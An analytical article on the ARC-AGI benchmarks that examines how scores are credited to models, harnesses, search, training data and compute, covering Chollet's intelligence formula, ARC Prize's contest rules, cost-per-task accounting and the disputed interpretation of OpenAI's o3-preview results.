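# How ARC Prize and François Chollet assign credit to models, search, harnesses and compute

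## What Chollet means by intelligence, and what the ARC tests measure

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of tests that measure how well a person or an AI system solves unfamiliar puzzles. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the tests, writes new versions and publishes the scores of commercial AI models, usually as a single percentage.

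That percentage can have several causes. In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newest test with ARC Prize's own software around the model, and 99.9% with OpenAI's software. Explaining either score requires looking at the system's parts separately, and a few terms are needed to describe them.

The *model* is the trained network, a fixed set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output. The *harness* is the software around the model, which controls the model's input, what information is kept between calls, which tools are available and how often the model is called. *Search* means generating and checking many candidate solutions, which can happen within a model's written-out reasoning or in an outside program that calls the model repeatedly. *Test-time compute* is the computation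 a system uses while answering, rather than during training.

### One small puzzle

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on its first contest, illustrates the test with a task numbered 0ca9ddb6. The test-taker gets a few pairs of coloured 9×9 grids, each pair showing a "before" and an "after", and must then produce the "after" for a new "before" grid. Most cells are black. Each blue cell gains orange cells directly above, below and on either side of it, and each red cell gains yellow cells at its four corners. Other colours stay as they are.

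```
. . .       . O .          . . .       Y . Y
. B .  -->  O B O          . R .  -->  . R .
. . .       . O .          . . .       Y . Y
```

The task is to find the rule, which the instructions never state. A person usually needs a few seconds. A machine can reach the answer in quite different ways, all of which earn the same point. A model might write the answer grid directly. It might reason at length, try "orange all around blue", and reject the idea because the corners stay black. A harness might have the model write two thousand short programs, run each on the demonstrations, and keep those that reproduce every "after" grid. Or the model might have memorized the answer, since this task belongs to the public training set and has been online since 2019.

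### Skill, and what it costs to buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been testing for skill and calling it intelligence. Developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by writing the necessary knowledge into the system by hand or by training it on so many examples that little remains for it to work out. In the extreme case, a large enough lookup table would be sufficient. A chess program that beats every human player may therefore be good evidence about its programmers or its training data, but almost no evidence about its ability to pick up a different game. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's summary of its principles, also concludes that when a system has task knowledge that people lack, its score reflects the developer's cleverness.

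Chollet's alternative is to define intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill, over some range of tasks, from less built-in knowledge and less practice. In slightly simplified notation his formula is:

$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\cdot\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The fraction on the right is the main part of the formula. *GD*, generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution to task *T* that even the best possible account of the practice material leaves unexplained. *P<sub>T</sub>*, the priors, is the share of the solution present in the system before it starts. *E*, experience, is the relevant new information the system receives while it practises. *C* is a curriculum, or one possible course of practice, and *P<sub>C</sub>* is its probability. θ is the level of skill to reach, and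 ω is a weight for how much one cares about the task.

As an invented example, systems A and B both reach 90% on the same task, start with priors of 0.2, and face a generalization difficulty of 0.6. A takes in 0.2 of experience and B takes in 0.6. The fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 for A and 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75 for B. They are equally skilled at the task, but A counts as twice as intelligent. If B's extra practice included puzzles very close to the test, so that its generalization difficulty was only 0.2, its fraction would drop to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Training on near-copies of a test lowers the fraction by both reducing the generalization difficulty in the numerator and adding to the experience in the denominator.

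Nobody can run this calculation on a real system. Chollet defines all three quantities using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, and no general procedure can compute that length. A language model's priors are also hard to measure because they include whatever it absorbed from trillions of words of text, and no one knows how much of that is relevant to coloured grids.

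So the test measures efficiency indirectly, by trying to limit the priors and experience that test-takers can draw on. Each task has its own rule, which limits how much practice on other tasks can help, and comes with only a few demonstrations. The puzzles presuppose only what Chollet, following developmental psychology, calls core knowledge: that objects persist and hold together, that agents pursue goals, and some counting, geometry and topology. They involve no English or general knowledge. If all test-takers bring roughly the same small amount of priors and experience, a higher score should mean greater efficiency.

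Chollet himself raised several doubts about how far it does this. He had not quantified the generalization difficulty of his tasks or established that a high score predicts anything else, and the set might be too small and too uniform. More recently, *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a system that produces the right output has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related problems, since the scoring checks only the final grid. For example, a solver could get the one test grid in task 0ca9ddb6 right with a rule that would fail on another grid of the same kind.

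### No term for compute

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. One of its speakers then asks what "efficiency" means in the definition. The question matters because the word is easily read in a way that the formula does not support.

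The 2019 formula has no term for computation. It measures how efficiently a system uses information, both what it knew at the outset and what it learned along the way. Chollet says that computation, time and energy could be added for particular purposes, and he distinguishes the computation needed to find a solution from the computation needed to run it. If system A in the example above had used a thousand times as much processor time as B, its score of 1.5 would not change.

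ARC Prize later added cost, which isn't part of the 2019 formula. Its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and describes the relationship as a key measure of efficiency. There may be good reasons for that, but the formula doesn't provide them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds in its analysis of cost and performance that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand, and it treats this as validation of Chollet's framework. The difference shows how little accuracy alone reveals about a system, but it can't validate a claim about information, because a cheap system may have had far more relevant training than an expensive one.

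### Stored programs and new ones

In October 2024, two months before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, Knoop and Chollet (2024) applied these ideas to the language models of the day in a talk, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. In his half, Chollet described a language model as something like a database of small programs. Training fills it with patterns that map inputs to outputs, and a prompt works like a query that fetches a matching pattern and applies it. The model has too few parameters to store every program separately, so it builds some out of pieces of others, which gives it a limited ability to generalize. Chollet argued that it still fails on slightly unfamiliar problems, however simple they are.

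Chollet gave simple puzzles as examples. He said models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for the shifts common in online examples. They could say how many sisters Alice's brother has when the puzzle used familiar numbers, but failed when it used unusual ones. Chollet gave no error rates. The hypothesis is also hard to test with puzzles like these, because he held that a model can do anything it has had the chance to memorize, so any success on a published puzzle can be explained as memorization. Settling the question requires problems that the model cannot have seen.

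In Chollet's view, the models lacked the ability to put together a new program on the spot. The established technique for that is *program synthesis*, which searches through combinations of basic operations, such as "find the blue cells" or "fill the neighbours", until one reproduces the demonstrations. It works from very few examples, but it suffers from combinatorial explosion. A hundred operations can form a million chains of three steps and a trillion chains of six.

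Chollet proposed using deep learning to guide the search. Chess players calculate step by step, but only for the few moves their intuition picks out, and a neural network could supply similar intuition about programs. It might suggest a rough sketch of the solution, or map the space of programs so that distance gives a fast, approximate idea of where to look. On this view, search is part of intelligence, so a system that composes a new rule for an unfamiliar grid should get credit for intelligence as Chollet defines it.

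Knoop made most of the case against counting blind enumeration as intelligence. According to Knoop and Chollet, an ensemble of hand-coded operations and brute-force search could already solve nearly half of the ARC tasks in 2020, before language models were of any use on them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later reached 43% on the public leaderboard by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task and checking each against the demonstrations. Each doubling of the number of programs raised his accuracy by the same amount. Knoop estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per task, or between fifteen and sixteen further doublings. A large data centre could do that, but Knoop denied that the result would be general intelligence, because people see a couple of plausible solutions and check those, and because efficiency matters to intelligence.

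That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the 2019 formula. A machine could start from a handful of general operations and try every program in order of length. Its priors would be slight, its only experience would be the demonstrations, and with unlimited processors it would eventually find the rule. Under the formula, it would score as very intelligent. The brute-force entries of 2020 avoid such a high score only because people had tailored their operations to ARC, which counts as prior knowledge. To rule out blind enumeration in general, a measure has to count computation against a system, as Knoop was in effect doing.

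OpenAI's o1, released the month before the talk, used extra computation at test time to search and backtrack through its own reasoning, and its accuracy followed the same logarithmic pattern. OpenAI had picked one computation setting for the product, and o1 would have scored lower with less computation and higher with more. Knoop therefore warned that single benchmark scores would become more and more deceptive.

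The MindsAI team of contestants also disagreed with Chollet's preference for explicit program search. Their paper, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), argues for deep learning with two additions at test time. The network first trains briefly on the puzzle, so its weights change from task to task. It then answers several altered versions of the test grid, reverses the alterations and takes a vote. The team reports 58% on the private tasks, the best result at the time. This is evidence against Chollet's broader claim in the talk that all curve-fitting inherently fails when faced with novelty, but it does not affect the narrower claim about a network with frozen weights that answers in one pass, since the gains came from work done after the puzzle arrived.

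### The foundation, the tests and the hidden tasks

According to its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize is a nonprofit funded by individuals, foundations and AI labs, with Greg Kamradt as president and a panel of outside academics that reviews its methods. It runs a prize competition for open-source solutions and a separate Verified Leaderboard of scores it has measured itself, mostly for commercial models. Its working definition of general intelligence is a system that learns as efficiently as humans do.

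The test has had three versions so far. ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's 2019 collection, and ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format with harder puzzles. People can solve both. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that each ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. By November 2026 the best commercial models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player gets a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a person (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

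Every generation has three kinds of tasks. *Public* tasks are open to everyone. *Semi-private* tasks are unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to commercial models through the companies' APIs, so they could leak. ARC Prize requires the companies to retain no data and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. ARC Prize uses *private* tasks only in the competition, where entries run offline. ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public, 100 semi-private and 100 private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

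Keeping tasks hidden prevents a model from solving a puzzle like 0ca9ddb6 by recalling a memorized answer. It does much less to prevent gains from practice on similar puzzles, because a developer can study the public tasks, generate thousands more in the same style and train on those. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tries to prevent this too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the public games demonstrate the format and leave out some of the mechanics of the private games, which are intentionally harder and different in kind.

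## Separate contests, cost per task and search added by outside teams

ARC Prize narrows down the explanations for a high score by hiding the tasks and by limiting what an entrant may use. Since 2024 it has run two tracks with very different limits, so the same percentage rules out different explanations depending on the track.

### The Kaggle competition

Teams enter the contest by uploading a program to Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, which runs it on the hidden tasks without an internet connection. In 2025 each program could use four NVIDIA L4 GPUs, and *ARC Prize 2025* valued that computation at about $50, double the 2024 allowance. ARC Prize calculates the private scores once, after the contest closes, and a team must publish its code before it learns its private score.

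ARC Prize describes the Kaggle budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or $0.42 each, yet it lists the 2025 winner at $0.20 per task. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) explains that one twelve-hour run covers the 120 semi-private and the 120 private tasks together. The $50 therefore covers 240 tasks, at $0.21 each.

Programs run without an internet connection, so they can't call GPT, Claude or any other model hosted on a company's servers. The tasks are private, so programs can't recall the answers. The budget is too small for the blind enumeration that a large data centre could manage.

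Guided search still fits the budget. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network. It evolves small programs, guided by hand-built pattern-matchers for core knowledge, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 Kaggle winner, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

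The rules also let nearly all the work done before the upload contribute to the score. The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA employees, with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Their network had about four billion parameters, tiny by commercial standards. According to NVIDIA, the team did its heavy reasoning in advance, while producing synthetic puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh put the training set at 3.26 million augmented samples, and the network then trained again, briefly, on each hidden task. The $0.20 covers only that final stage, so it leaves out most of what Chollet's formula would call the system's experience.

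Adding synthetic training tasks doesn't always help. When Nguyen and Trinh trained NVARC's released network further on 1,920 real ARC tasks, its average semi-private score rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. Adding as many as 95,993 synthetic tasks of their own gave no further improvement.

Their work with a second model, the open reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B, is more useful for assigning credit because the hardware stayed the same while the score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. They trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from changing the procedure for running it. The new procedure enforced a limit on thinking time, gave every test grid one long attempt before any grid got a second, and had the model write a Python program after each answer and check it on the demonstrations. ARC Prize had already measured the unmodified model, without the twelve-hour limit,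 at 42.4% for $0.45 per task. So the procedure seems mostly to have recovered performance that the model had lost to the time limit. A Kaggle score therefore partly measures how well a team schedules its computation, even on fixed hardware.

### The Verified Leaderboard

ARC Prize announced the second track, then called ARC-AGI-Pub, in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024), because the Kaggle rules excluded the models many people were curious about. The track's successor, the Verified Leaderboard, accepts two kinds of entry.

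For commercial models, ARC Prize requires the provider to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that much business is under pressure to make its model good at things other than ARC. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model receives the task and returns a grid, without code execution or web search.

The other kind is a system by an outside team, which may call any API sold to the public. The team must publish the whole system, which must run from a Kaggle notebook in under twelve hours, though the notebook can use computers rented elsewhere. The system may cost up to $10,000 to run, or $83 for each of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, about 400 times the Kaggle allowance. ARC Prize does not limit the computation or money spent on pre-training the models a submission uses.

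The $10,000 ceiling also officially applies to ARC Prize's own runs of commercial models, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a run that cost $26,000.

ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores to catch systems tuned to the public tasks. The two scores must be within three points on ARC-AGI-2 and within ten on ARC-AGI-1. The program that won the 2020 contest would fail this test, because it scored 39% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. Tuning may not explain the whole drop, since the public tasks were probably easier. Plain GPT-4o, which nobody had tuned for ARC, also fell, from 9% to 5%.

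This check can't detect practice on similar puzzles, which raises both scores together. ARC Prize's 2025 results post gave a reason to think this is happening. ARC Prize's prompts present the grids as arrays of numbers and mention neither ARC nor colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, but couldn't say whether this was intentional or how many points it added.

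Scores also vary by chance, and ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once. When Nguyen and Trinh repeated identical runs of the NVARC network, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a lead of two or three points on tests of this size is weak evidence of a real difference.

### What cost per task measures

For a commercial model, ARC Prize multiplies the token count by the provider's list price and divides by the number of tasks. For example, a run on 120 tasks that produces 60 million tokens at $12 per million would cost $720, or $6 per task. ARC Prize deliberately uses the list price rather than the provider's own costs, which are secret.

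Kaggle addresses the brute-force problem by forbidding large expenditure, while the leaderboard permits it but plots cost per task against the score. ARC Prize also connects the plotted points for one model at several reasoning levels, and the resulting curves typically flatten as thinking time increases. Readers can then see that a model's higher score came from a larger budget.

Price is an unreliable measure of computation, though. If the provider in the example halves its price, the cost falls to $3 per task while the computation stays the same. The leaderboard's notes mark some costs as provisional because ARC Prize used the price of a related model, and ARC Prize has revised its cost figures for OpenAI's o3. The horizontal axis also mixes two kinds of price. A Kaggle entry's cost is the rental value of four GPUs, while an API price includes any margin the provider adds and may help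 pay for training the model.

The comparison with people is even less reliable. ARC Prize's figures for human test-takers are about $5 per ARC-AGI-1 task and $12.78 per ARC-AGI-3 game attempted. A game is a different and longer piece of work than a task, and the second figure counts failed attempts, so the higher figure doesn't mean people became less efficient. Both figures are fees for people's time, so they would also change with local wages.

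A rough calculation shows that whether a person or a machine looks more efficient depends on whether we measure energy or dollars. Case and Danger cite a median of 2.3 minutes for a human attempt at an ARC task. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the attempt uses roughly 0.0008 kilowatt-hours. For the 2025 Kaggle winner, four L4 GPUs running at their maximum of 72 watts each for twelve hours over 240 tasks would use about 0.014 kilowatt-hours per task. That is nearly 20 times as much energy as the person uses, although the person costs 25 times as much, at $5 per task against $0.20. The person also gets far more of the answers right. Cost per task is a fair guide to what a buyer would pay, and it can help reveal a brute-force result, but it can't establish whether a machine is more efficient than a human in any sense relevant to Chollet's theory.

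### Search written by outsiders

From the start, ARC-AGI-Pub listed outside systems separately from the models they called. It listed Greenblatt's program-writing system under his name at 43% on the semi-private tasks, and GPT-4o, the model inside it, as a baseline at 5%. Readers could see that most of the score depended on what Greenblatt had added.

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, beat that result in December 2024. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes his method as a kind of evolution. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a batch of Python functions, and Berman's software ran them on the demonstrations and kept the ones whose outputs came closest to the correct answers. The model then wrote variations on those, for up to 500 functions per task. Berman also kept some dissimilar candidates to avoid narrowing the search too early to a wrong idea. He reached 53.6%, against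 14% for the model alone.

By the end of 2025 ARC Prize was calling such methods *refinement loops*, a general term for procedures that propose a solution, test it, and revise it based on the result. It added a leaderboard category called Model Refinements and verified an entry there from the company Poetiq, which had built it on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| System | Model alone | With outside search | Semi-private tasks |
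|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 5% | 43% | ARC-AGI-1 |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 53.6% | ARC-AGI-1 |
| Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% | ARC-AGI-2 |

ARC Prize published costs for Gemini 3 Pro with and without Poetiq's refinement loop. The model alone solved 31% of tasks at $0.81 per task. With the loop, it solved 54% at about $31 per task, 38 times as much. Over a hundred tasks, the model alone would cost $81, or $2.61 per solved task, and the refined system would cost about $3,100. Each of the 23 additional solutions therefore cost about $131.

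The score can't simply be divided into 31 points for Google and 23 for Poetiq, because Poetiq's loop solves nothing without a model that can propose decent candidates. ARC Prize notes that the model must also already have knowledge of the domain. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per task, which suggests the loop wasn't merely exploiting a quirk of Gemini. But the results post doesn't include a run of plain Gemini on the same $31 per task, for instance by asking it 38 times and taking the most common answer. Without that run, we can't tell how many of the 23 points came from the loop's design rather than the extra spending.

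ARC Prize expected general-purpose loops of this kind to move "behind the API" as companies built them into their own services. The leaderboard would then credit the same work to the model. To some extent this had already happened. ARC Prize describes a model's chain of thought as a form of refinement, and on one task Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens where Gemini 3 Pro used 96. Yet ARC Prize counts Deep Think's long reasoning as part of a Google product and Poetiq's as a refinement of one. The category usefully shows who wrote the loop and who pays for it, but it doesn't mark a difference in the kind of computation.

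Loops built by outside teams kept improving for a while. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks by 25 December, for under $8 per task, after switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and adjusting its prompt and code. In February 2026 the top verified score was 72.9% at $38.99 per task, from Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Land's own run on the public tasks scored 76.11% for about half that cost, which is further evidence that cost per task depends on more than the method.

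*Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that by the middle of the year, an outside system by Imbue had reached 95.1% at $8.71 per task using Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Google's Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62. The paper warns that models may have seen the public tasks in training. Still, a model developer's own version of extended reasoning was evidently not yet the best available. By November, the best commercial models had largely caught up without outside systems. ARC Prize had expected this, although the companies don't disclose enough to confirm that built-in loops caused it.

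### The two tracks from 2024 to 2026

In early December 2024, just before OpenAI announced its o3 results, the tracks were level. Berman led the leaderboard with 53.6%. On Kaggle the best eligible entry, by a team called the ARChitects, had 53.5%, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) records 55.5% for MindsAI, which was not eligible for the prize. The leaderboard allowed roughly a thousand times as much computation. (In dollars, going by the later valuation of the Kaggle machines, the gap was nearer four hundredfold.)

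So a large budget made little difference that year. The ARChitects made up for their smaller budget by training both beforehand and on each task as it arrived. A team from MIT and Cornell used a similar approach on the leaderboard, with 400,000 synthetic tasks and a much higher spending limit, and scored only 47.5%.

A year later, the tracks' results had diverged on the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVARC scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model, scored 37.6% at $2.20 and Poetiq scored 54%. ARC Prize said that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy, but that the efficiency gap "remains bottlenecked by science and ideas".

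That gap closed within twelve months. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the results of 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, led with 91.25%. Nguyen and Trinh give the 2026 limits as four L4 GPUs and twelve hours, as does *ARCANA* (2026). ARC Prize reserved its more powerful GPU for the ARC-AGI-3 contest, so bigger machines don't explain the jump. At the 2025 valuation, the allowed compute still costs about $0.21 per task, compared with ARC Prize's efficiency target of $2.50 for the 2025 Grand Prize.

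It is harder to say whether science and ideas produced the gain. Some of it came from outside the contest. The unmodified Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% for $0.45 per task, well above the previous year's winner, because its developer had paid for better pre-training. More came from engineering, which took skill but was hardly a new idea about intelligence. Nguyen and Trinh got their best result, 56.67%, with a 125-billion-parameter open model. They fit it onto the contest hardware by deleting over 40% of its specialized sub-networks, which freed memory for working on more problems at once.

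It also leaves them 35 points behind Chen. New ideas may well account for much of that gap. Faisal mentions a result that also suggests this. A network of just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch without a large company's pre-training, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, beating the 2025 winner's score. ARC Prize's claim could therefore be right about the last 35 points but wrong about the earlier ones. All the winning code is public, so other researchers can test this by removing parts of Chen's system and running it again.

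## OpenAI's o3: what ARC Prize credited and how the figures changed

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 appeared on the leaderboard in December 2024 without any outside team's software. Any search behind its score was therefore OpenAI's own, and OpenAI had disclosed little about how the model worked. ARC Prize tested a version that never went on sale, which it now calls o3-preview.

### The December 2024 test

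ARC Prize ran o3-preview on the 100 semi-private and 400 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. At OpenAI's direction it tested each set at two levels of compute, with either 6 or 1,024 samples per task. A sample is one complete attempt from the same prompt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
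| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

The best earlier semi-private score was Berman's 53.6%. OpenAI's o1 had reached 32% at its highest effort setting, according to the launch chart in Simon Willison's live notes. A list by Knoop in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) puts o1 Pro at about 50%.

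With six samples, o3-preview already scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks. Increasing the number of samples to 1,024 multiplied the computation by about 171 and added 11.8 points, or roughly 1.6 points per doubling. The extra samples can therefore explain only those 11.8 points. ARC Prize published no score for a single sample, so it is unknown how much of the 75.7% came from using six samples instead of one. It also didn't say how the samples were combined into one answer. Interconnects and *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* both assume that the most common answer was chosen.

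ARC Prize ruled that the six-sample run fell within the leaderboard's $10,000 cap and gave it first place. It reported the 1,024-sample score without ranking it. It also required every reported result to include efficiency, using cost as a first approximation.

### What the runs cost

OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3, so ARC Prize borrowed the prices of other OpenAI models and changed its choice twice. The first figures work out at about $60 per million tokens, which Interconnects gives as the price of o1's output. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, about ten times higher, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro, $80. Multiplying each price by the semi-private token counts and dividing by 100 tasks gives:

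| Price in use from | Per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The three rows give different prices for the same work by the model, so anyone comparing published figures needs to know which price each one is based on. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, put the larger run at $346,000, which is 172 times $2,012, the first published cost of the smaller run. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported a rise from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* gives $20,000, which matches none of the three prices.

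The ruling on first place also depends on the price. At $600 per million tokens, the six-sample run on the semi-private tasks costs $20,100, twice the cap. The 2024 rule that Interconnects quotes applied the $10,000 cap to all 500 tasks, public and semi-private together. Under that rule, the six-sample runs cost about $8,700 at the first price, $86,700 at the second and $11,600 at the third. The entry qualified when ARC Prize made its decision, but at today's price it qualifies only if the cap excludes the public tasks.

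ARC Prize's table also seems to contain a figure left over from the March revision. It still lists the public six-sample run at $66,772, or $167 per task, which is 111 million tokens at about $600 per million. Willison recorded the original figure of $6,677 in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. At $80 per million, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per task. In the table, a public task appears to cost six times as much as a semi-private one, although it used fewer tokens.

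Willison estimated that the larger public run cost $1.15 million by multiplying the smaller run's cost, $6,677, by 172, the ratio ARC Prize had given for the two levels of compute. But the larger run used only 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one on the public tasks, which supports only about half his estimate. ARC Prize doesn't explain why this ratio is so much lower than 172.

Later claims of progress also depend on which price is used for o3-preview. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at roughly 1/390 of o3-preview's cost. If that ratio is based on $4,560 per task, GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $12 per task. If o3-preview's price were $34,200 instead, the same $12 would mean the cost had fallen about 2,900-fold.

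### Chollet's explanation

Chollet, who wrote the December post, credited the result to a new architecture and denied that spending alone explained it. Four years of larger models had taken the GPT series from 0% to 5%, and he argued that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced o3's scores.

The claim about GPT-4 is true in practice but a little too strong. Greenblatt's system had already raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, so extra compute can improve an older model's results substantially, even if Knoop's estimate of 100 million programs per task made the remaining gains impractical. o3-preview's performance with six samples was certainly different from that.

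Chollet's account of the difference follows his earlier proposal to let a neural network guide a search for programs. In his reading, o3's programs are chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out before it answers. The model explores many possible chains, backtracks from bad ones, and uses its training to decide where to look. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which explores a tree of moves and uses a network to evaluate positions. He supposed that a second model evaluated o3's chains.

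He also said this fell short of his proposal in two ways. Software can test a Python program by running it on the demonstrations, but only another model can judge a chain of thought in English, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. The system also depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

All of this was conjecture, because OpenAI hadn't published how o3 works. Chollet calls it speculation when he introduces it, but in his post's conclusion he states without qualification that o3 works by a form of program search.

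OpenAI's staff described a simpler system. In posts collected in *o3 oh my*, Nat McAleese called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and attributed o3 to more of the same training. Brandon McKinzie said the prompt involved no clever techniques, only a plain instruction to find the common rule, in a format McKinzie chose because it looked clean. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), by an OpenAI employee who didn't work on the o-series, describes o3 as proposing solutions and testing them within its own reasoning until one works.

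Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued in Interconnects that tree search wasn't needed to explain the costs either. A price of $5,000 per task seemed to imply 80 million tokens. Divided among 1,024 independent samples, that is about 78,000 tokens each, which is an ordinary length for a reasoning model, whereas a single answer of 80 million tokens would be far longer than a model could write. ARC Prize's token counts support this explanation. They average about 55,800 tokens per sample in the six-sample run and 55,700 in the larger one, so the larger run looks like the same procedure repeated more often, though the counts can't show what happened inside each sample.

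The two sides agree on more than it first appears, because a model that proposes rules, checks them and discards the failures is searching, whether or not a separate program manages the process. They differ on how to assign credit. Under Lambert's explanation, nearly all of it goes to the training of a single model, with a simple vote added, while under Chollet's, some goes to an evaluator that nobody outside OpenAI has seen. The statements by OpenAI staff support Lambert's explanation, and although the staff had an interest in the matter, they knew how the model worked.

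Pfister and Jud gave intelligence no credit for o3's result. They argued that a program can solve ARC tasks by trying vast numbers of combinations of a few known operations, because it can check each candidate rule against the demonstrations before submitting an answer. Most real problems don't allow such checks in advance. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the coffee, and a robot can rehearse in simulation only if its designers know the domain well enough to simulate it. They concluded that o3 had used knowledge and computing power to search a space that the test had already defined.

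Their point about the test is good and applies to every system that checks its answers against the demonstrations. Their account of o3 is weaker, because the main evidence is Chollet's own speculation about "an enormous number of paths". The token counts suggest a much smaller search. Even at one token per cell, a 20×20 grid takes 400 tokens to write out, so the tokens in six samples could hold about 840 complete grids. This isn't a strict limit, because the model can reject an idea without writing out the whole grid. But 840 is less than half of Greenblatt's 2,048 programs and far below 100 million.

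Some of the jump may have come from o3 reading the grids more accurately rather than reasoning better. Mikel Bober-Irizar, also in *o3 oh my*, observed that language models do much worse on ARC tasks as the grids get larger, while people don't. Enlarging the grids without changing the solutions cut the number of tasks o1-mini solved by 80%. If o3 was the first model that could reliably keep track of a typical grid as text, earlier models' scores had understated their reasoning.

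### Training on ARC tasks

ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" on its charts because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, about 300 of 400 tasks. OpenAI gave no further details. ARC Prize acknowledged that it hadn't tested a version without this training and so didn't know how much of the score came from ARC data.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, collected the objections in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. He complained that viewers of OpenAI's launch video might have thought o3 took the test without preparation, as a person would, when it had trained on hundreds of examples. He also objected that the published charts left out other groups' work with scores between o1's and o3's, which made the improvement look bigger. By Marcus's account, Chollet publicly agreed that it would have been best to show results for the model without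 ARC training.

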